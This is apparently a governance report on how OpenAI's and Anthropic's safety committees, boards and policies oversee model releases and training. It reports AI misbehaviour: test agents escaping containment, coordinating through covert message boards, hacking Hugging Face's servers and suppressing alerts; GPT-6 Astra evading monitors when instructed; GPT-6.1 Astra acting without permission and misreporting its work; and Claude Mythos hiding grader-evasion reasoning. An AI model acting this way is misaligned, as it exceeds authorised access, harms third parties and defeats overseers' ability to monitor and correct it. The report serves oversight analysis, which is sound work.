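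OpenAI would therefore have to give three weeks' notice before moving its head office to Seattle, but the memorandum requires no notice before it releases a model that can break into well-protected computer systems. Even reducing the SSC's authority requires only "advance notice" to the Attorney General, with no number of days specified. The unpublished contract may contain a notice period for releases, but outsiders have not been able to check.

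One reason for the difference is that the Attorney General's office protects charitable assets, so takeovers are much closer to its usual work than model evaluations. Another is that OpenAI updates its models constantly, and a three-week wait before every minor update would be unreasonable. But the parties could have avoided that problem with a notice rule almost identical to one the lawyers had already written for another purpose. It would have applied only to models that reach a new capability threshold or that the SAG has flagged, and the notice period would have started when the committee received a complete set of test results.

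### Two formal delays and many questions

In the interview with O'Brien, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. Six months later he answered a similar question under oath in Musk v. Altman. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of his testimony on 12 May 2026: "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which also delayed the models, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*, reported his testimony about the two formal requests live from the courtroom.

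Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does something. He has an interest in presenting it as effective, but he described specific events that OpenAI's records could contradict. His mention of a "final review" suggests that the committee normally looks at a model before launch, which favours the stronger reading of the approval right. The word "requested" suggests a weaker right, since members with a veto would not need to request anything, though he may have been speaking politely about a power that everyone in the room knew he had.

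The SSC can delay a launch informally by asking a question, if the launch cannot go ahead until managers have answered it. Managers can answer without admitting that the model is dangerous, which may explain why there was no pushback. The delays may also have lasted only a few days and come before anyone had set a launch date, in which case they caused OpenAI almost no disruption. Kolter's published testimony does not give the names of the models, the dates, the length of the delays or the safety concerns behind them. Without those details, we cannot tell whether the SSC has ever stopped a release after the commitment point.

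### GPT-6 Astra, cleared in September 2026

GPT-6 Astra would have been a natural case for the SSC. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. The timing of the release was still unclear, so OpenAI could slow down without cancelling a public launch date. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay.

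OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In one test it took control of a computer through a hardened browser. OpenAI nonetheless believed that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model, and did so on 3 September. Only a small group of testers initially got access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

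The evidence on Astra's safety was mixed, which made a second opinion worth having. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In simulated tests that tempted the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

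Monitoring was also one of the safeguards the release depended on. OpenAI answers that the worrying results came from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor overall, and that monitoring is a second safeguard behind training the model to behave. This is a reasonable case for release, but a cautious director could have accepted all of it and still asked for two more weeks to test the monitors.

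It is not known whether any director did. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the safety overview names the SSC or the SAG. The announcements use "we" throughout and do not identify who judged the safeguards sufficient. If paragraph 9 means what it appears to mean, the committee must have approved the release. It would have had nearly four weeks if it followed the evaluations closely from early August, or two days if it received only the final file on 1 September. Kolter's two formal delays can't include Astra, because he testified about them in May.

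The rules were also unfinished. OpenAI had planned to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, so the April 2025 version contained no specific safeguards for one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without updating the framework, and argues that the company was improvising its safeguards when it needed them.

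The missing standard made the SSC's power to halt a release harder to use, although the formal power was intact, since paragraph 11 lets the committee halt a release even when the thresholds permit it. A member who wants to refuse a release can normally point to a requirement that the company has failed to meet. With Astra, the member would also have had to invent the requirement, after the company had already announced that it would release the product "soon".

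OpenAI did add one earlier checkpoint. Astra and similar models had to pass what the company calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use them. An evaluation at that point can stop a model while few people depend on it. The safety overview does not identify who decides whether a model passes or who can waive the requirement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before launch

On Monday 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised and for telling them what work it had done. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model scored worse than GPT-6 Astra on tests of alignment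 (how well it does what people want). It sometimes went ahead without asking permission and was not always honest about what it had done, though it was better than earlier models at finishing long tasks without giving up.

OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, within days or weeks of the decision. Staff had presumably begun preparing for the launch, so stopping it was disruptive. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* notes that the announcement came one day before the company's annual developers conference, where it has presented new models.

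Even so, OpenAI lost about as little as a company can by cancelling a launch so late. The reports mention a planned month but no publicly announced date. The previous Astra was less than four weeks old, OpenAI had introduced two other GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon. OpenAI had also spent the summer explaining why its agents had gone where they were not supposed to, and a new model that was worse at staying within its limits would have been awkward to defend.

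The decision is encouraging about the company's own testing, because staff found a problem and management gave up a more capable model as a result. In April 2025 management had overruled a vaguer warning from its testers. But the accounts of the decision attribute it to the company and quote its head of safety systems, who works for management, and none of them mentions the SSC. The committee may have insisted on the decision, approved it or simply heard about it afterwards. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI can stop a release when its own managers agree that it should, but is no evidence of what would happen if the committee wanted to stop one and the managers didn't.

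### Part-time members and an unpublished contract

The most detailed criticism of the SSC comes from Not For Private Gain, written by lawyers at Encode AI and at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They openly regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they rate OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. Their doubts are mostly about whether the committee's members can use that power well.

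All four members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The nonprofit announced its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly for grantmaking. In his closing argument, Musk's lawyer emphasized that it had hired employees only a month before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

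In OpenAI's defense, Lopatto and Field report that Kolter told the court about 200 people at the company work on safety, in teams that build safeguards, run evaluations and investigate misuse. The 2024 announcement had already promised the committee regular contact with those teams. A nonprofit with a handful of employees could hardly repeat their work, and trying would be wasteful. But the safety teams work for the PBC, whose managers decide what they work on and can decide what they send to the committee. The teams can tell the members a great deal about a model, though somebody who works for the members would be more likely to tell them that a launch date has been set.

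Two or three people might be enough for that job. They would need to read the release calendar, attend planning meetings and ask which test results were still missing. The committee may not need management's agreement to get these staff. Paragraph 13 of the California memorandum requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit board's view prevails if the two disagree. The nonprofit's directors are therefore partly responsible if the SSC still has no staff of its own.

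Nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the PBC's board, all except Kolter. The nonprofit can remove the PBC's directors, but in practice its directors would be removing themselves. Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot platform Poe is a major OpenAI customer. The two directors who joined in July 2026 run Nubank and BNY, banks that are also customers.

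The overlap should, however, make late notice less likely. Some SSC members sit on the PBC's board, so the whole committee should know about a launch once it is on that board's agenda. A fully separate committee would be more independent but would probably find out later. OpenAI can also reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that paragraph 8 forbids the others to put shareholders' interests first on safety questions. Directors on both boards must attend yearly training on these duties, given by the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers.

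The secrecy is harder to defend. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish the contract terms that define the SSC's approval right, the board's September 2024 decision, and an account of when the committee has delayed releases. It also asks for confirmation that the contractual rights would survive a stock market listing, which OpenAI reportedly plans for 2027 or sooner. Kolter's argument for confidentiality has some merit, because members speak more freely in private and a test result can reveal a weakness to attackers, but neither reason applies to the contract or the number of delays.

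Some of this information may come out in the PBC's first public report on its mission, due around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October 2026. The agreements require such a report at least once a year. By the same anniversary, the nonprofit's board must have a second director who serves only on that board. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the commitments in September, OpenAI had met neither requirement, though neither deadline had passed. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to cover how and when the SSC has used its authority. Three dates for each major release would also help: when managers chose the launch day, when the committee received the test results, and when it gave its answer.

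## The Hugging Face incident of 2026, when harm came before any release decision

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a command line. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so there was no launch for the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to delay. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack, but testing continued. OpenAI has since added checks during training and given outside assessors limited access. California has sued the company.

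### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on 26 August with a longer technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the 27 June alert, and Not For Private Gain gives the restart date.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
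| Late May | An agent uses an improvised message board, and agents reach the internet without permission. | One internal team |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, which responders trace to agents in an evaluation. | On-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents crash an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident. | Leaders handling the incident, who are unaware of the message board |
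| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations after repairs. | Staff running the evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate, and it links its agents to the attack. | OpenAI's investigators, then Hugging Face |
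| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement. | The public |

The team that noticed the signs in May had the first chance to warn others. Whatever the team did with the information, it did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. Those leaders did not know that the message board existed, or what it meant that agents working on separate tasks were talking to each other.

By 27 June the on-call staff had traced the alert to a particular evaluation. According to Not For Private Gain, they advised that stopping it "was not required". That may have seemed reasonable at the time, because OpenAI was running tests in which models had to find and exploit security flaws, so behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere could look like part of the test. But stopping would have lost only some computing time and perhaps a few days, since the research model had no customers and no launch date.

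The restart on 7 July was a better moment for a review because the evaluations were already off, and a reviewer who wanted more time only had to leave them off. The security team had fixed the faults it knew about and had accidentally erased the message board while rebuilding the service. If the leaders had known what the other team saw in May, they could have asked whether the repairs would stop the agents from communicating again. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

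The attack involved about 700 agents. According to Axios, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

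OpenAI could have known earlier. It already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had not switched them on for these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had in late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, though the July versions may have caught less. The company concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

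Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers the attack but leaves out May and June, when people at OpenAI noticed the signs and decided to carry on. Public information about those decisions therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

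### Why a veto over releases did not help

Nobody proposed to release the research model, and it did its damage while OpenAI was still testing it. Even if the SSC had held the strictest possible veto over launches, with a month's notice of each one, the attack would still have happened.

OpenAI's safety rules had a similar gap. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level, which OpenAI had not yet assigned to any model. Staff could therefore comply with the framework and still test a very capable model with fewer safeguards than the models sold to customers had. Testing this way has a practical purpose, since the tests are meant to measure what a model can do without safeguards, but a model most needs secure containment while its safeguards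 are off.

European law has the same gap. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this model.

On paper, the SSC's contractual approval right covers safety decisions in development, so its members might have been able to object to the restart if they had known about it. No public record shows whether anyone told the SSC about the signs in May, the alert in June or the outage in July. Not For Private Gain raised the question in September and called on OpenAI to answer it in its first annual report on its mission.

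On 24 July, after the attack, a spokesperson said that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Such oversight is useful because it lets the committee's members ask why nobody stopped the tests, but it cannot undo the attack.

Four part-time directors could not have assessed every alert from OpenAI's research systems, and sending them every alert would bury the important ones. The directors could reasonably expect to hear when agents leave their test environment, or when the company wants to restart tests after a security incident. The staff-run SAG could respond within hours and would be better placed to make the first judgement.

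Checking a model once, before staff begin to use it, would not be enough either. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another model, built for long tasks and used by a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. A committee that had approved the model based on those tests would also have needed to hear about the later failures.

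### Emails to executives and a letter to the committees

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with worries that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report republished by DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company introduced no additional security measures.

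This exchange suggests that a release date can influence safety decisions long before a committee reviews the release. The research model had no launch date, but OpenAI was testing other models that did, and the executives wanted those tests finished. An employee who asked for better monitoring was therefore asking the people responsible for meeting the deadline to accept a delay. By the time the SSC sees test results, someone may already have decided to run the tests with less supervision to save time.

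The Times saw the messages, which makes its account stronger than one based on memory alone, but the employees remained anonymous. The newspaper acknowledges that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

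According to the same report, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions. The reported emails went to executives, and it is not known whether any of these concerns reached the SSC. If employees could write to the committee directly, it would not have to rely on executives to pass on complaints about those executives' decisions.

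In October, three safety researchers who had lost their jobs, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter to OpenAI's board members, the SSC, the SAG and the company's Mission Advisory Council. Financial Express reports that they asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that employees no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts.

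Two of them had done work related to the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators, and the letter says he believed he was following company policy in communicating with them. Balesni worked on keeping models' reasoning readable to monitors. According to the letter, he had coordinated with board members and executives before the dismissals and had received their support.

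On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the investigation had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. The company denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it never dismisses anyone for that. It agreed with the letter that the whole industry needed to commit to keeping models monitorable.

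The researchers deny leaking information or mishandling it outside established procedures. Wang said OpenAI told her it had dismissed her for accessing an executive's inbox. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT team to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she reported it at once. OpenAI has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge between the accounts. Even if it was right about all three, employees who cannot tell what is allowed may decide it is safer not to talk to an outside investigator or a director.

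### Pauses, safety cases and a faster way to stop

OpenAI's first major response was to pause some of its training. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which models attempt tasks and are rewarded for success, on the latest models it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August while it improved its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems. The company says these research delays were costly, though pausing one evaluation in June would have delayed far less work.

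After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The alert of 27 June was not a false alarm, since the responders had found the agents behind it. If this rule had been in place and OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe, the responders would have had to pause the evaluation even though they did not understand the danger. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

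A second pause followed on 20 September, when a research model in training got around the new restrictions and gained limited internet access. This time a monitor caught the problem during training. IT Home, a Chinese technology site, reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The Times reported that a later review found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed.

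By November OpenAI had also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's work anywhere in its research systems within 35 seconds. A monitor can trigger the stop. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop working until it is running again. This is an improvement on relying on each team to shut down its own tests, but it still depends on a person or monitor recognising a reason to stop. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

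The change most relevant to a committee is the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that the company should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities are hard to predict, and said the company was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

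OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. During research, the emphasis is on containing the model. Before and during internal deployment, staff test whether it behaves as intended and monitor it closely. External deployment adds protections against misuse by the public. IT Home reports that OpenAI now uses safety cases throughout training and accepts that they will slow its releases. According to The Insider, any research task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case.

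For the safety committees, much depends on who gives that approval and whether the committees must see the case. If a policy says only that a committee "may" review it, managers can decide which cases to send, and members who receive none cannot tell whether any existed. If the committee must receive every case before a large run begins, members can treat a missing case as a warning. Late delivery would also matter less than before a launch, because a training run has no public date, so members could ask for another week without embarrassing the company.

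Review by stage would also slow research, including safety work, if the committee had to meet before each of the many small experiments that researchers start. The largest runs are few and take a long time to plan, so requiring a review before each one is much easier to defend.

### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and that it linked the agreements to a commitment to independent assessments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

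Depending on the assessment, the assessors can use some of the internal resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes each project's terms in detail.

| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Needs to involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
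| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, with a broader assessment of monitoring not yet agreed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are short. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. Assessors may therefore never see a message saying that an alert looks strange or that a test has to finish by Friday.

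Apollo's publication rules are less restrictive. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

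thezvi argues that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had wanted to analyse internal incidents such as the one at Hugging Face, but its first assessment covers a single training run. All three dismissed researchers regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise, and Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise". They have reason to be critical of their former employer, but the limits they object to are in the published terms. OpenAI told NPR, in WXPR's report, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

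The terms give the assessors access and some rights to publish, but no power to stop a training run or delay a restart or release. If METR had been examining the research model's training in May, it might have found the agents' messages in the records and understood them sooner than OpenAI did. It would then have had to persuade someone at OpenAI to act. A public report several months later would have come after the attack.

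The assessors could be more useful if they had to report serious findings to the SSC immediately, because they would know what was happening in training and the committee has the authority to act on it. Outside organisations would not gain control over the company's research. Transluce's second assessment, in early 2027, is due to include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would bring one assessor closer to the committee's work.

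### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day the company signed the agreements with the assessors. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes his office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

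Bonta described the attack as one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Not all of these were confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been minor. If the number is right, though, a committee that heard only about releases would have missed a large part of OpenAI's safety record.

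Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general. He is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models broke into outside systems during tests. But this does not rebut the more specific allegation that OpenAI continued despite warnings.

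The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance. It wants court orders changing how the company works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK reported the filing, and no later step in the case is publicly known. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit whose board the SSC belongs to. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. If the case continues, the state could use it to demand the committee's records, which might show whether members knew about the message board before 11 July.

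## Anthropic's responsible officer, board and outside trust

Two executives at Anthropic decide whether to release a model: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of the company's policy on catastrophic risks. They must report their decisions to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees with no financial stake in the company, but only after they have approved a risk assessment. The board and the Trust have an approval right in one situation, which depends on how the executives justify going ahead. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and it kept this power when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

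### Who decides, and who hears about it afterwards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, relies on Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report describes the dangers of the company's models and the safeguards against them, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Staff specialists write a draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and make the final decision on any plans to develop or deploy models. They must then "promptly" send the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the report, their decisions and the criticism.

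The chief executive and the RSO must both approve the report, so the RSO appears to have a veto. But the policy has no rule for disagreements between them, and it does not stop the chief executive from replacing an RSO who refuses too often.

The board and the Trust must both approve the report if "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose a similar risk, plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. For example, if tests show that a new model could help terrorists make a pathogen, and the executives want to release it because a competitor's model can already do the same, either the directors or the trustees can block the plan. If the executives argue instead that their own safeguards make the model safe enough, they need nobody else's approval. The policy also leaves judgement calls about its interpretation to the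 RSO, so one of the two people who made the decision would probably decide whether the board and the Trust vote on it.

This approval right is least useful for a model far ahead of its competitors. The executives could hardly claim that such a model adds little to the existing danger, so they would have to justify it on other grounds, and the board and the Trust would then have no formal say.

Anthropic does not issue a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis, but the executives do not have to show that analysis to the board or the Trust first. When staff start using a risky model internally between reports, Anthropic reviews that decision in the next Risk Report, which may come several months later.

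| Body | When it hears of a plan to train, use or release a model | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive and RSO | Before, because they decide | Any of the three |
| Board | After the executives approve a Risk Report | A plan that rests largely on marginal risk. Otherwise it must overrule or replace the chief executive. |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | After the executives approve a Risk Report, though regular briefings cover training and test results | A plan that rests largely on marginal risk. Otherwise it must replace directors. |
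| Outside reviewers, if appointed | Within a week of the board and the Trust | Nothing |

The trustees may well learn about a model early through the briefings, but the policy sets no dates for these briefings. The board also has a safety and risk committee. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard on the company's stock market filing, the committee's members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. They would be the obvious people to warn before a difficult release, but the policy gives their committee no role.

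### From version 2 to version 3 of the policy

The earlier policy gave a cautious director more grounds to object. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk at an acceptable level. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes this as an implied commitment to pause. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

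Version 3.0 removed the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delaying a model in two situations, both involving AI that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe, and Anthropic must delay until it matches their precautions. Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not create an obligation the board could enforce.

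Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund report a second reason, which is that a company has an incentive to conclude that its models have not crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers expensive safeguards or a pause.

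Critics object that Anthropic let people believe the promise was unconditional. In an online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled years of conversations in which Anthropic employees never said the promise depended on other companies. The written promise was always conditional, but the escape clause was in a footnote, and few people read footnotes. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but became more positive, mainly because they think the Risk Reports and a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding safety goals, make the company more transparent and help compensate for the dropped promise. They also preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. They still suggest requiring the board to sign off on models above a certain capability level,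 which they consider an easy way to increase accountability.

The change makes it harder for the board and the Trust to object. Under the old policy, a director could point out that a required safeguard was missing. Now the director has to argue that the benefits do not justify the risk, a judgement on which the executives are much better informed. The notice rule is also looser. Under version 2.2, the Trust received a deployment decision before the release, but the current rule depends on the timing of a Risk Report that may appear months later.

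### Outside reviewers and dissenting staff

Anthropic offers more information in return for the weaker commitments. An outside reviewer must assess a Risk Report if it covers a model above the research-automation threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. Most reports will probably not meet both conditions, and so will not require review. Since April 2026, however, the Trust has been able to demand a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. This helps the trustees, who have no laboratory of their own and would otherwise have to rely on the company's account.

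The review comes late, though. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments could arrive as late as 37 days after the trustees received the report, when the model may already have been on sale for a month. Trustees with an approval right could refuse to vote until the comments arrived. Anthropic wants to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and the Trust see the report, and may make this compulsory later. The embedded assessors it promised in September might notice problems sooner.

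Employees can object to a decision by commenting on a draft Risk Report, and executives must pass these comments on to the board and the Trust. At least 200 employees also receive the final report without redactions, which makes a serious problem difficult to hide. Before July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted version, but Anthropic decided that some of the information was too sensitive to share with a growing workforce.

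Employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, the recipients must include a director. Anthropic promises to protect employees from retaliation for reporting, and in March 2026 it published revised rules that let staff ask informally whether something might be a violation.

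The board gets a quarterly summary of these complaints. It hears about one promptly only if the company has substantiated it and found a material safety risk. If an engineer reports on Monday that someone skipped a required test before Thursday's launch, and the investigation takes until the following week to confirm it, the board may not hear until after the launch. The procedure also covers only breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a release is permitted but unwise has to rely on the comments to a Risk Report.

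### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes the model as the company's most capable to date, with much higher test scores than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The model could find unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them without human help. According to Section 1 of a third-party summary of the card, an early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the policy took effect.

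Before that, Anthropic held an internal review that it had not used for earlier models. A team that included specialists in alignment and in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) tested the model for 24 hours before staff could use it as an agent, according to *Section 4a* of the same summary. The reviewers therefore heard about the model before wide internal use and could hold it back while they tested it. The summary does not identify who would have decided what to do if they had found a problem.

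The review came at a good time, because nobody had yet built their work around the model and another day or two of testing would have disrupted little. But 24 hours is very little time to judge a model that can hide what it is doing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to avoid detection by the grader and left this out of its written notes. Anthropic reported that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model was "greatly improved", though reckless and deceptive behaviour did not seem completely absent. If any of those incidents happened after the review, wider use revealed something the reviewers had missed.

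Anthropic then decided against a general release and gave access only to partners who would use the model for defensive cybersecurity. For the first time, it published a system card for a model that the public could not buy. Its assessment of the model's alignment risks (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 7 April, six weeks after staff had begun to use the model.

Amodei and the RSO presumably decided to withhold the model, since the policy puts them in charge of deployment, but the published summary attributes the decision only to the company. The company withheld the model because of its cyber capabilities, though the policy did not require this. Version 3.0 had just removed all references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed only as something under assessment.

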